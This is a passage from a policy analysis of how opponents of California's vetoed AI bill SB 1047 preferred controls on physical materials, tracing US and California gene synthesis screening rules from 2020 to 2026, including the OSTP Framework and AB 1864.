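Eshoo could have been much more specific with Rivas, because she and Senator Ed Markey had already sponsored a bill on the subject, the Securing Gene Synthesis Act. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group that favours AI safeguards, credits the bill as the first proposal for mandatory screening standards. It proposed a federal rule on a physical step in making a biological weapon, the kind of measure she and Lofgren were recommending, but they did not mention it in the letter of 19 August.

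The White House had gone further than Congress. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI told federal agencies to reduce the misuse of synthetic DNA and RNA by developing a screening framework and restricting federal purchases. In April 2024, Representative Julia Brownley, a Democrat from California, led a letter from members of Congress supporting the order. They urged the White House to produce the framework without delay (Office of Rep. Julia Brownley, 2024). They also wanted money for screening, reports twice a year on confidential tests of the system, and work with other countries to make screening rules compatible.

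This proposal was far more concrete than anything in the letter to Rivas. It named the activity to control, the office responsible and a way of checking whether the controls worked. Americans for Responsible Innovation counted five Republicans and five Democrats among the proposal's signatories. *Brownley Leads Bipartisan Bicameral Effort to Establish Biosecurity Guardrails in DNA Research*, from the office of Rep. Julia Brownley, lists them. None of the eight members who later wrote to Newsom is on the list, although this was the most specific congressional appeal that year for the kind of control that Lofgren and Eshoo recommended. Their absence doesn't show much, since members of Congress sign some letters and miss others, and Eshoo had her own bill.

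The purchasing restrictions in Brownley's letter bind only people who spend federal money, so Americans for Responsible Innovation was generous in describing the letter as a call for mandatory screening. A university laboratory with a federal grant would have to buy from a supplier that screens its orders, but a private buyer could go elsewhere, and an attacker is much more likely to be a private buyer. The restrictions can still help if suppliers screen every order to keep their federally funded customers, but they can't compel a supplier that does without those customers. The Securing Gene Synthesis Act was meant to address this weakness by making screening compulsory.

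Congress did not pass it. In early 2026, Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced another bill to screen sales of dangerous synthetic DNA (Idaho Business Review, *US lawmakers introduce bill to screen sales of potentially dangerous synthetic DNA*, 2026). The bill would also begin to consolidate biosecurity rules scattered across the federal government. The same year, GEN's *Open Letter in Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* was still asking Congress to make screening mandatory "this session". So when Lofgren and Eshoo told California to leave the matter to Washington, the most relevant federal rule was a proposal, and it remained one for well over a year.

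Supporters of SB 1047 had predicted something like this. Wiener told the Chronicle that, apart from banning TikTok, Congress had passed no major technology regulation "since computers used floppy disks". *The Tech Industry is the Biggest Blocker to Meaningful AI Safety Regulations*, an article in Lovely's newsletter Obsolete, reported that Wiener would have preferred "one strong federal law" but did not expect to get it. Lovely argued that the eight members' letter made such a law less likely, because it showed that Democrats would probably have blocked binding safety rules too. He noted that many signatories had taken large sums from the technology industry.

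The donations are a reason to examine the members' arguments closely, but they do not show that physical controls are a bad idea. Lovely's prediction also goes a little too far, since a member of Congress can oppose rules on AI models and sincerely support rules on DNA orders, as Eshoo's record suggests. The 2026 bill had senior sponsors from both parties, unlike most proposals for binding rules on AI models in 2024.

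After the veto, others reminded the members of what they had promised. Bloomberg Government's *Vetoed California AI Bill Renews Pressure for Congress to Act* (2024) quoted a letter telling them that they had cited federal work as the alternative to a California law. Americans for Responsible Innovation wrote to Nancy Pelosi and some of the same members that week, but mainly to ask for whistleblower protections, according to MacKenzie's *ARI Urges California Members to Lead on AI Following SB 1047 Veto*. Lofgren welcomed the veto. In House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024), she said that the issue belonged at the federal level and that Congress and the administration were "both moving on AI governance", but she did not mention physical tools.

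### Encode Justice's reply

Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice, which co-sponsored SB 1047, gave the members their fullest answer. He wrote *Setting the Record Straight* the week after the letter of 15 August and addressed it to the eight members and Pelosi. He told them that if they thought a state was the wrong body to act, they should write a federal law aimed at the same risks. Congress can preempt state laws, so California's bill would not have prevented a national standard later.

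This is a good answer to the complaint about jurisdiction. Lofgren and Eshoo had said they usually defended California's right to pass its own laws, for instance on privacy and car emissions, but that the federal interest in AI was too great. Preemption protects that interest without requiring a state to wait. *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024) also argued that states had to act while Congress was deadlocked, and called SB 1047 "the bare minimum for effective regulation".

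While companies wait for Congress to preempt a state law, they must comply with it. If several states legislate, companies must comply with several versions, and Engine warned that start-ups would find such a patchwork harder to manage than one national rule. That burden would have been modest while California was the only state with such a law and few developers trained models large enough to be covered, but it would have grown as other states copied the bill.

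Gandhi also called the choice between current harms and future catastrophes a false one, and said his organisation worked on both. He did not extend this argument to the choice between controlling materials and regulating models, and his reply does not discuss physical controls. He could have accepted the proposal and pointed out that SB 1047 did not prevent Congress from passing Eshoo's bill. An attacker may have to get past both a model's refusal to help and a supplier's refusal to sell, which are separate obstacles.

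### Models from outside California

Lofgren and Eshoo also preferred physical controls because they thought the bill would have "minimal effect" on anyone trying to build a weapon, inside California or out. They argued that if California restricted the open release of capable derivatives (modified versions of a model), someone could release the same derivatives in another state and Californians could download them.

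They said the argument leaves out how derivatives are made. Nobody can modify an open-weight model until its developer releases it, and SB 1047's ban on unreasonably risky releases took modified versions into account. If the ban had worked, a person in Texas would not have had the model to modify. Gandhi added that the bill covered every company doing business in California, so a developer could not escape it by moving its headquarters.

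The argument is stronger for original models. A foreign developer with no business in California could release a dangerous open-weight model, and California could do very little about it. One release would be enough, because copies spread everywhere at once. Car emissions, which Lofgren and Eshoo mentioned, are different because a state gets most of the benefit by cleaning up most of its cars. Restraining nine out of ten developers may help only until the tenth releases a comparable model.

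Governments and suppliers can use that time to improve their defences. California also had unusual reach over the likely sources in 2024. Newsom wrote in his veto message that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were based in the state. "Minimal effect" is also wrong for hosted models, which users cannot copy. If a Californian company makes its hosted model safer, attackers in other states and countries face the same safeguards.

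A federal law on models would have much the same problem with models from abroad. Lofgren and Eshoo recognised AI's international reach and wrote that the federal government would have to negotiate rules with other countries. Physical controls are better because they work wherever the model came from. Someone who downloads a foreign model must still obtain a pathogen or the means to make one, and a supplier can refuse to provide them. But suppliers operate abroad too, which is why Brownley and her colleagues wanted screening rules that worked across borders.

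This reasoning supports controlling materials, but it does not show that only the federal government can do it. A state can forbid the delivery of a machine or a package to its residents much more easily than it can stop a download. The organisers of the 2026 open letter urged states to consider their own screening requirements. California was by then considering a bill that would bar manufacturers from selling or delivering DNA-making machines to customers in the state unless the manufacturers followed the federal screening framework, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, *Gene synthesis equipment manufacturers and providers* (2026).

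## How gene synthesis screening works and what it cannot stop

The federal screening framework was the most developed physical control that SB 1047's opponents could have recommended in 2024. Laboratories buy DNA and RNA from companies that make them to order. A researcher sends a sequence as a string of letters, one for each chemical unit (nucleotide), and the company ships the molecule.

The idea of checking these orders is much older than the debate about AI. Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026) trace it back more than 20 years in *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*. In 2006, a federal advisory board recommended common screening standards and suggested requiring federally funded scientists to buy from companies that met them. The government issued voluntary guidance in 2010 but did not attach a funding condition until 2024.

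### One order through the 2024 Framework

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) released the Framework in April 2024 and revised it in September. Suppose a university laboratory orders a gene from a company that follows the Framework.

The company first compares the sequence with those of pathogens and toxins that the government already regulates. These are the "select agents", which federal health and agriculture officials consider a severe threat, and, for international orders, the items on a Commerce Department export list. According to a guide to the rules from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, the company checks each stretch of 200 nucleotides, and the protein it would encode, for its closest known match. If that match is to a regulated agent, the stretch is a "sequence of concern" unless it also occurs in an unregulated organism. The exception exists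 because related organisms share many ordinary genes.

The company also checks who is buying. According to the release note for OSTP's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024), it should assess every customer's identity and, if the order contains a sequence of concern, verify that the customer is legitimate. A vaccine laboratory with a good reason to study part of a dangerous virus can therefore still buy that part. The September revision let companies skip the legitimacy check for sequences that match a regulated agent but have no known role in disease or poisoning.

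If the company cannot resolve its doubts about a suspicious order, it should report the order to the FBI. It must also keep records and meet basic information security standards, according to *White House publishes framework for Nucleic Acid Screening*, a summary on an online forum. The records could help investigators trace a purchase later, and security matters because an order can reveal a customer's unpublished research.

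Companies vouched for their own compliance. An authorized representative had to sign a statement, update it every January and promise to tell customers if the company stopped following the Framework. SB 1047 was stricter on this point, because it required AI developers to get an outside audit every year.

### Shorter sequences and benchtop machines

The Framework had a second stage, planned for 13 October 2026, in which companies would check every stretch of 50 nucleotides instead of 200. This would bring many smaller orders under the rules, but it would also make screening harder, because short sequences are more likely to resemble something dangerous by chance. Epstein and colleagues report that the risk of false alarms was already a reason not to screen short orders in 2006.

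The definition of a sequence of concern would widen on the same day. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* explains that it would include sequences known to contribute to disease or toxicity even if they did not come from a regulated agent. Ram (2026), in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*, described this as a shift from resemblance to function. Eleven days before the deadline, he reported that the government had not issued its promised guidance on applying the new standard. DNA companies thus had much the same complaint as AI developers about "reasonable care", because a general standard covers threats that no list includes but leaves companies unsure what they have to do.

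Benchtop synthesisers need separate rules because they let a laboratory make DNA itself, without sending an order to anyone. The Framework gave their manufacturers duties parallel to those of DNA sellers, including checks on the identity and legitimacy of customers. Federal health guidance, which ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening* summarises, also asked manufacturers to make machines that identify a sequence before producing it. (ASPR is the US health department's office for emergency preparedness.)

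### A condition on buyers

During the SB 1047 debate, no federal law required DNA companies in general to screen their orders, though OSTP recommended it. Recipients of federal money for life-sciences research, however, had to buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop machines only from companies that followed OSTP's Framework. A company that ignored the Framework would lose those customers.

*Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* cites estimates that about three-quarters of American customers for synthetic DNA receive federal funds, which gave sellers a strong commercial reason to comply with the funding condition. But *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* gives an estimate that about 25 percent of research on human pathogens in the United States has no federal funding, and the condition did not apply to the people doing that research.

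When Representatives Lofgren and Eshoo recommended federal rules for physical tools in August 2024, the Framework, the most relevant federal rule, was still at least two months from taking effect. Funding agencies had 180 days from its release, until late October 2024, to impose the condition. In September, the month of Newsom's veto, OSTP added a grace period until April 2025.

The Framework also had a weak legal basis. President Biden had ordered it in Executive Order 14110, his October 2023 order on AI, which President Trump rescinded in January 2025. Mehta and Hopkins write in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (2026) that the rescission called the Framework's standing into question. The purchasing condition was still due to begin on 26 April. On 5 May, Trump signed Executive Order 14292 on biological research, which gave OSTP 90 days to "revise or replace" the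 Framework (White House, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*, 2025).

OSTP missed the deadline by 15 months, and in the meantime specialists disagreed about what the rules were. Epstein and colleagues thought the May order had cancelled the funding requirements, while *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* treated the old Framework as in force until OSTP revised it. Many companies kept screening voluntarily despite the confusion. Still, this history is awkward for anyone who thought federal physical controls made a state law on AI unnecessary. A president could suspend or replace the Framework without a vote in Congress, whereas only California's legislature or voters, a court or a federal law could have removed SB 1047 once it was enacted.

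### The policy of November 2026

The White House issued the replacement on 5 November 2026 and plans to phase it in by October 2027. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, by two specialists at the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit organisation that works on weapons of mass destruction, describes a much tougher policy than the one it replaced:

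| | 2024 Framework | November 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply to keep federal money | Recipients of federal life-sciences funds | The same |
| Shortest sequence covered | 200 nucleotides, falling to 50 in October 2026 | 50 nucleotides |
| Who checks the screening | Companies attest to it themselves | The standards agency NIST verifies the screening tools and tests suppliers |
| Benchtop machines | Controls on their sale | New machines must also refuse any job that a verified screening tool has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use |
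| Records | Suppliers keep them | Suppliers keep them for at least eight years |

A researcher's whole institution can now lose its federal funding for up to five years over a violation. The policy also applies the False Claims Act, a law against defrauding the government, so a false assurance of compliance could be expensive.

But like the Framework, the policy does not bind private buyers. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (Wang, 2026), a Chinese newspaper's summary of a report in *Science*, quotes several experts who welcomed the policy but worried about its gaps. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University pointed out that it does not cover benchtop machines already in use. The government encourages but does not require manufacturers to buy these back. Drew Endy of Stanford University doubted that NIST would get enough money for all its new work.

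Only Congress can readily extend the screening duty to the whole market. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Report Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025) asked Congress for clearer authority to regulate beyond federally funded buyers. The Cotton–Klobuchar bill in the Senate would make the Commerce Department require screening of orders and customers. A House bill on the same subject, H.R. 10197, went to committee on 31 August 2026, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026). In November, NTI was urging sponsors to merge the two bills and pass the result early in the next Congress. California had its own bill, AB 1864. Two years after the veto, federal screening requirements still apply only to some buyers.

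Many sellers want that to change because of an earlier scare about liability. In 2004 Congress made it a crime to synthesise the smallpox virus without authorisation, with a minimum sentence of 25 years. The law defined the virus so broadly that it arguably covered the harmless relative used in the vaccine. Epstein and colleagues recount that DNA companies feared that filling an ordinary order could make them accomplices to a serious felony. The companies formed a consortium in 2006, partly to lobby for sensible rules on their own industry before something went wrong. Few of SB 1047's opponents responded to their own fears of liability by lobbying for rules on themselves, though Anthropic came close.

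Competition gives responsible sellers another reason to support mandatory screening. Gammack, whose company makes synthetic DNA, argues in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that screening delays orders and sometimes means turning away business, so a company that skips it may win the sale. His argument is self-interested, since a mandatory rule would also burden his competitors, but it explains well why voluntary screening tends to decline.

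### How reliably companies screen

The best figures are for screening software. *Inter-tool analysis of a NIST dataset* describes a blinded test in which every tool flagged more than 95 percent of the sequences of concern and correctly sorted more than 97 percent of all the test sequences. These are good results for a baseline test, but they do not measure how well companies screen orders. A company with an accurate tool can still fail if it leaves some orders unchecked or its staff approve flagged orders too easily.

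Screening does not seem to obstruct much ordinary research. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* reports a trial of one system, SecureDNA, on more than 150,000 sequences that companies in the United States, Europe and China had made for real customers. The system matched 0.85 percent of the sequences to a controlled organism or a human virus, and a company would have to look more closely at those. About half of the matches were to viruses that no rule covered. The trial gives little evidence of how many dangerous orders the system would miss, because very few real orders are dangerous.

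Even a few expert reviews can be costly when DNA is cheap. In 2009, two of the largest DNA manufacturers proposed replacing expert review with an automatic check against a continually updated list of dangerous sequences. The automatic check was faster and cheaper but less thorough, and after criticism the companies dropped the plan within months.

How many companies screen is less certain than how accurately they do it. Mehta and Hopkins write that by 2024 the major companies commonly screened their orders but smaller ones did so inconsistently. According to *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026), the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio wants more than 80 percent of companies to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and 90 percent to identify sequences of concern correctly in realistic tests. These targets are ambitious for the industry, but meeting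 the first could still leave almost a fifth of companies without full screening, and an attacker needs only one supplier. Researchers have also found weaknesses in screening itself, and some expect AI-designed sequences to make lists of known threats less reliable.

Foreign suppliers widen the gap in screening. China has about 34 percent of the world's DNA synthesis providers, according to ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*. It has no national screening rules, although some large Chinese companies follow an industry standard. The UK has only voluntary guidance. The European Union is considering a mandatory law with fines of up to 5 percent of a company's worldwide annual revenue.

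American rules could still affect orders from other countries. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that American customers buy 30 to 40 percent of the world's synthetic DNA. They think a US law requiring screening by every company that sells to those customers could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of global orders. That depends on companies screening all their customers once they have to screen some, which would often be simpler but is not certain.

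### SB 1047's other harms

Like other physical controls, screening works whichever model an attacker used, including an open-weight or foreign one. But it can stop an attack only if the attacker needs to order or print a dangerous genetic sequence, and most of the harms the bill covers do not involve one.

| Harm in SB 1047 | Can synthesis screening help? | Main existing controls |
|---|---|---|
| Biological weapon made with synthetic DNA or RNA | Yes | Screening itself, and criminal law |
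| Biological weapon made from an existing sample | No | Laboratories need federal authorisation to hold select agents, and export rules restrict shipments abroad |
| Chemical weapon | No | The Chemical Weapons Convention bans these weapons and subjects the most dangerous chemicals to declarations and inspections |
| Radiological weapon | No | The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and many states, including California, license the users of radioactive materials |
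| Nuclear weapon | No | Federal licences control uranium and plutonium at home, and international inspectors monitor civilian nuclear material in most other countries |
| Cyberattack on critical infrastructure | No | The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes attackers, and federal standards require large power companies to protect their control systems |
| Serious crime by a largely autonomous model | Only if the model needs synthetic DNA or RNA | No dedicated regime |

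Lofgren and Eshoo had good reason to say that "robust controls" already existed for many physical threats. For example, a person needs a licence to hold plutonium, and a chatbot cannot supply the material. The controls on chemicals have more gaps, because Congress let the main federal programme for securing chemical plants against terrorists expire in July 2023 and had not renewed it when Newsom vetoed SB 1047.

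Besides criminal law, the main downstream control on cyberattacks is for potential victims to improve their own defences. That requires action by thousands of utilities and hospitals rather than a few suppliers.

### Whether screening and model duties compete

The best case for treating screening as a substitute for duties on AI models is that it does more good with less disruption. A DNA company sees the exact sequence and knows the customer, while an AI developer often sees only an ambiguous question. Screening delays few legitimate orders and doesn't restrict open-weight models. It also has support that model duties lacked in 2024. The chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed the June 2026 letter for mandatory screening, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), a notice from one of the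 letter's organisers. Legislators have limited time, and a bill that both parties and the affected industry support may be a better use of it than one that divides them.

The best case for having both model refusals and DNA screening is that they fail in different circumstances. Someone who has removed the refusals from a downloaded model may still have to get an order past a DNA company's screening. A model can still refuse to help someone who steals a pathogen from a laboratory freezer, which screening would not catch.

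Whether duties on model developers are worth adding to screening depends partly on how much screening already stops. Suppose, using invented figures, that 100 people try to use AI to make a biological weapon from synthetic DNA. Screening alone would stop 90 of them, and safeguards on models alone would stop 50. If the two work independently, 10 people get past screening and the safeguards stop 5 of those, so adding model duties halves the remaining danger. If screening stopped 99 people, the same duties would stop only 0.5 more on average, and their cost would be much harder to justify. This calculation somewhat overstates the benefit of combining the two, because a skilled attacker is more likely to get past both.

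The case for replacing model rules with screening therefore becomes stronger as screening approaches full coverage. It was weak in 2024, when the funding condition had not taken effect, and it is only somewhat stronger now, because the government has a serious policy only for the buyers it funds. Better screening could also have made SB 1047 easier to comply with. The bill forbade releases that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, and in a case about biological weapons, a court would presumably have considered how likely an attacker was to obtain the necessary materials. Screening would have made that less likely, so developers could have met their duty with lighter precautions.

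## California's gene synthesis bills, 2020 to 2026

Opponents of SB 1047 who preferred physical controls could pursue them at the state level without waiting for Congress. California legislators first proposed mandatory screening of DNA orders in 2020, and in 2021 they sent Newsom a bill requiring it. He vetoed that bill but signed another in September 2026.

### The bills before SB 1047

Rudy Salas, a Democratic assembly member from Bakersfield, wrote the 2020, 2021 and 2022 bills. Assembly member Marc Berman wrote the bill that became law in 2026.

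| Bill | Main requirement | Who checks | Maximum penalty | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AB 1966 (2020) | DNA companies and makers of synthesis machines need a state certificate | The state health department, every two years | $1,000 a day | No committee hearing |
| AB 70 (2021) | The same companies join an industry consortium or have the state verify their screening | The consortium, or the health department every two years | $1,000 a day | Vetoed |
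| AB 1963 (2022) | Public universities write guidance on buying from companies that prevent misuse | The universities | None | Law |
| AB 1864 (2026) | DNA companies and makers of benchtop machines follow the 2024 Framework and say so publicly | The Attorney General, by suing | $5,000 a day | Law |

AB 1966 would have given the state the most work. The health department would have written the screening guidelines and certified every company, and a person would have had to review any order that contained a dangerous sequence. These details come from the California Assembly Committee on Health's *AB 1864 (Berman)* (2026), which misprints the older bill's number as AB 1986. The committee never held a hearing on AB 1966, so there is no vote by which to judge its support.

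AB 70 left more to the industry. Its final text, the California Legislature's *Gene synthesis providers* (2021), would have required a company either to join the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group with its own screening rules, or to show the health department that its screening was at least as good. Anyone who received state money or used state facilities would have had to buy from companies that met this requirement or risk losing that support.

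The case for AB 70 was that scientists had shown they could build deadly viruses from pieces of DNA ordered online, yet no rule required companies to check their customers or orders (Valley Voice, *Salas’ AB70 tackles bioengineering virus threats*, 2021). Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins testified for the bill at a July hearing (*Testimony of Gigi Gronvall on AB70 “Gene Synthesis Providers”*, 2021).

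AB 70 passed its final votes 35–0 in the Senate and 67–0 in the Assembly, according to LegiScan's *CA AB70*. LegiScan's *Roll Call* shows that five of the Senate's nine Republicans voted for it and the other four were absent. Newsom vetoed the bill on 5 October. Legislators did not override the veto, although both votes had exceeded the two-thirds majority needed to do so.

In his veto message, Newsom (2021) objected that the state could charge companies fees before it had set up the programme and before they had to comply. He called this structure "not implementable" and said that any state money for a new programme belonged in the annual budget process. He questioned whether a "patchwork of state and federal regulations on biosecurity" was the most effective response to an international problem, though he did not dispute that DNA companies should screen their orders.

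The complaint about fees was accurate, but the problem was easy to fix. AB 70 let the department charge companies from January 2022, three years before they had to comply. An earlier version, in LegiScan's *Gene Synthesis Providers*, allowed fees only for administering the checks, so lawmakers had created part of the problem while amending the bill. The complaint about a patchwork was harder to address, because any state law adds to a patchwork. But federal guidance on screening was only voluntary in 2021, so a state requirement would not have conflicted with a binding federal one.

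Salas returned in 2022 with the much smaller AB 1963, which Gronvall also supported in *Hearing to Discuss AB1963 “Gene Synthesis Providers”*. The bill required the California State University to write purchasing guidance and asked the University of California, which largely governs itself, to do the same. The universities began asking suppliers to confirm that they screened. Natalie Gehred (2026) reports in *AB 1864*, an analysis for the Senate's health committee, that many suppliers did not reply with a confirmation, though most of the requests dated from 2023 and practice may have improved since. When legislators debated SB 1047, California's law on gene synthesis screening therefore did little more than provide for purchasing guidance at two university systems.

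### What AB 1864 requires

Newsom signed AB 1864 on 30 September 2026, and it became Chapter 852 of the 2026 statutes. The final text in GovBuddy's *AB 1864* (2026) records his approval, and the bill history in CalMatters' *AB 1864* (2026) gives the same date and chapter. It was not an urgency measure, so it should take effect on 1 January 2027.

The law covers companies that sell synthetic DNA or RNA and manufacturers of benchtop machines. They may not make these products in California, or sell or deliver them to customers there, unless they follow the Framework as revised in September 2024 and state on a public website that they do. A supplier in Texas or China must comply if its customer is in California, whether or not the customer has federal funding. Within the state, this closes the largest gap in federal policy, which does not cover privately funded buyers.

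Legislators turned the Framework, a guidance document, into law by requiring companies to do what it says they "should" do and leaving what they are "encouraged" to do optional. The state law delays the provisions that the Framework scheduled for October 2026 until 13 October 2027. Until then, companies need not check sequences as short as 50 nucleotides or look for dangerous genes that a customer has split across several orders.

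Under AB 1864, only the Attorney General can sue, for up to $5,000 per day of violation, depending on its seriousness. A company in violation for a full year would owe at most about $1.8 million, much less than the $10 million or more that a first violation of SB 1047 could have cost an AI developer. But AB 1864 is stricter in one respect, because the state can seek the penalty for the violation alone, while SB 1047's final text required actual harm or an imminent threat.

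The law's opening findings also declare that suppliers must "take due care in order to avoid creating unreasonable risks of serious injury". SB 1047 would have put a similar duty on AI developers. The suppliers' duty conflicts with Y Combinator's 2024 position that responsibility belongs to those who abuse a tool and not to those who make it, since it places responsibility on the supplier of a dangerous gene even though someone else would make the weapon.

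The California Senate Judiciary Committee thought the bill would probably survive a constitutional challenge over interstate trade, because it treated companies inside and outside the state alike and its burden did not clearly exceed its local benefits. Andreessen Horowitz had argued that SB 1047 failed the same balancing test because its benefits were close to nil. The committee's reasoning was brief, and courts may weigh the burden and benefits differently, but a rule that applies to sales within the state is easier to defend than one that governs how a company trains a model.

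### Will companies comply?

AB 1864 relies on companies to report honestly on themselves, and the evidence on that is discouraging. Gehred cited a 2025 map of the industry by the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, in which only 69 of more than 700 suppliers and manufacturers had confirmed that they screened. The industry consortium says its members have about 80 percent of the world's commercial gene synthesis capacity. Both figures can be right if the large companies screen and most of the many small ones don't. Some companies may also screen without having confirmed it.

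Gehred also described a test in which the Engineering Biology Research Consortium ordered sequences of concern for customers who looked legitimate to varying degrees. The test showed that neither membership in the industry consortium nor a company's own statement was enough to keep dangerous sequences from going to fraudulent companies or home addresses. AB 70 would have accepted membership in the industry consortium as proof of good screening, so it would have had the same weakness. AB 1864 penalizes a company that breaks its word only if the Attorney General finds out, and it requires no audits.

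The California Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1864 (Berman)* (2026) reports that the state's Department of Justice expected enforcement to cost $1.2 million in the first year and $2.3 million a year after that. The estimate includes three lawyers and $1 million for outside consultants. A few test orders a year would cost far less and would probably reveal more than reading companies' websites.

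Some cases will also be hard to judge. The California Assembly Committee on Judiciary's *AB 1864 (Berman)* (2026) warned in April that the Framework lists a "multitude of things" for companies to do, some in vague terms. A machine manufacturer, for example, should have a process to assess whether orders are legitimate, "such as through verified user accounts". The committee suggested clearer, more prescriptive language, but the final law still only refers to the Framework.

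### The biotechnology industry's objections

Biocom California, which represents biotechnology, drug and medical device companies and research institutions, opposed AB 1864 in April unless lawmakers amended it. The original bill would have let the health department replace the Framework with later federal standards. Biocom said this gave sweeping authority to an agency without the expertise to use it, and that biosecurity was a matter for the federal government. It also objected to checking shorter sequences, looking for genes split across orders, screening beyond the lists of regulated agents and requiring machines to detect tampering. It said these measures would burden small companies and slow research while offering "uncertain biosecurity benefits".

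Opponents of SB 1047 had said nearly all of this about AI. Industries usually object to new duties. But lawmakers found it easier to satisfy Biocom. On 18 May they removed the health department's power to change the standard, and the California State Assembly's *AB 1864 (Berman)* (2026) then recorded no opposition to the amended bill. Later amendments gave companies the extra year to prepare for shorter sequences and split orders, and raised the daily penalty from $1,000 to $5,000.

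The May amendment removed the department's power, which supporters had valued because it could have kept California's rules in step with federal ones. Without it, the September 2024 version of the Framework remains the state's standard until the legislature changes the law. The White House replaced that version on 5 November 2026, five weeks after Newsom signed the bill. A company with both federally funded and Californian customers will have to meet the new federal policy and promise California that it follows the old one.

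This is a mild case of the patchwork Newsom warned about in 2021. The federal policy is stricter on most points, so a company that meets it should have little trouble with California's. The wider definition of a dangerous sequence may cause more difficulty. It becomes binding in California in October 2027, but federal officials have less reason to issue their overdue guidance on it now that they have replaced the Framework.

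### Who supported AB 1864

The Assembly passed the bill 78–0 in May and accepted the Senate's amendments 77–0 on 20 August. The only sign of dissent is in the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, which gives the health committee's vote as 10–0 in one place and 10–1 in another. SB 1047 had passed the Assembly 48–16.

The sponsors were Encode AI and the Secure AI Project, two advocacy groups. Encode AI, formerly Encode Justice, had also sponsored SB 1047. By late June the supporters included Anthropic, the California Medical Association, the state's nurses' association and the Kapor Center, along with 12 individuals. The California Federation of Teachers had been on earlier lists of supporters.

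The sponsors argued that voluntary screening puts responsible companies at a disadvantage and lets attackers buy from companies that don't screen. They pointed to Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that tried to make biological weapons in the 1990s and failed partly because it had to collect samples from nature, which someone who can order DNA no longer has to do. Their other example, an illegal laboratory officials found in Reedley, California, in 2023, was weaker. The laboratory stored HIV, malaria and the virus that causes COVID-19, but nothing in the sponsors' account suggests that it had used synthetic DNA, so screening might have made no difference.

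AI also featured in the case for the bill. The California Assembly Committee on Health cited *Can Large Language Models Democratize Access to Dual-Use Biotechnology?* (2023), in which students without scientific training spent an hour with chatbots. The chatbots suggested four potential pandemic pathogens and named DNA companies that were unlikely to screen orders. The committee mentioned no comparison with an ordinary internet search, so the exercise is weak evidence of how much risk chatbots add, but it suggests that companies that don't screen may be easy to find.

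Anthropic, the only AI developer on the supporters' lists, told the Senate's health committee that AI was making dangerous biology easier to design, so safeguards had to be built into models and paired with protections such as screening. Encode apparently also saw the two as complementary, since it had sponsored a bill on each.

The committees' lists of supporters and opponents of AB 1864 from March, April and June do not include Meta, Andreessen Horowitz, Y Combinator or OpenAI. They also omit the technology trade groups that had fought SB 1047, such as NetChoice, Chamber of Progress and the California Chamber of Commerce. Their absence does not mean that they opposed AB 1864, because organisations rarely write to a committee about a bill that does not affect their business, and they have little reason to support one that passes without dissent. No DNA company is on the lists by name either,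 although many want mandatory screening.

### The chief executives' letter to Congress

Some large AI companies did support mandatory screening in June 2026, but at the federal level. The chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed the open letter to Congress. OpenAI had opposed SB 1047 most clearly of these companies. Google and Microsoft had lobbied over the bill, and Anthropic had cautiously come to favour it.

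The signature was consistent with OpenAI's earlier preference for federal law and required little of the company. But legislators now have a public request from its chief executive, which they did not have in 2024, and that request makes it harder for OpenAI to dismiss biological misuse as speculative.

### Could California have done this in 2024?

Mandatory screening had political support well before SB 1047. Legislators from both parties had passed AB 70 without a vote against it, and from April 2024 they could have adopted the federal Framework instead of writing their own standard. Yet the legislative histories in the committees' analyses of AB 1864 list no screening bill between AB 1963 in 2022 and AB 1864. Opponents of SB 1047 who wanted to regulate materials could have asked a legislator to revive AB 70 without the fees, but there is no sign that any of the main opponents did.

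Newsom's 2021 veto would have given a sponsor in 2024 reason to fear another. AB 1864 avoided most of what he had disliked. It charged no fees, created no programme in the health department and adopted a federal standard word for word, although the Attorney General's work still needs money from the state budget. None of these changes depended on a scientific advance, so lawyers could have drafted a similar bill two years earlier.

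The gene synthesis law might not have passed as easily before 2026. By then, AI models had become much better at virology, the federal purchasing rule had stalled, and executives of leading AI companies were asking for legislation. Any of these changes may have made a state law easier for Newsom to accept. It is not yet clear whether the law will stop dangerous orders, since nobody has had to comply with it.

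The motives of SB 1047's opponents are harder to establish. Someone who sincerely preferred physical controls in 2024 might have said little about them because SB 1047 was the bill under debate, because DNA was outside their expertise, or because they expected Congress to act. Someone who mainly wanted to avoid regulation would have behaved much the same. OpenAI's support for screening in 2026 is consistent with either motive, and the company could also have changed its mind as its models improved.

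## How the veto message treated the argument

In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), Newsom accepted only part of the case for regulating misuse. He objected that the bill selected models by size and cost and ignored how people used them. But he agreed with Wiener that California had to act before a catastrophe, and he never wrote that the law should leave model development unregulated.

### The message and the four premises

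| Opponents' premise | What Newsom wrote | Did he accept it? |
|---|---|---|
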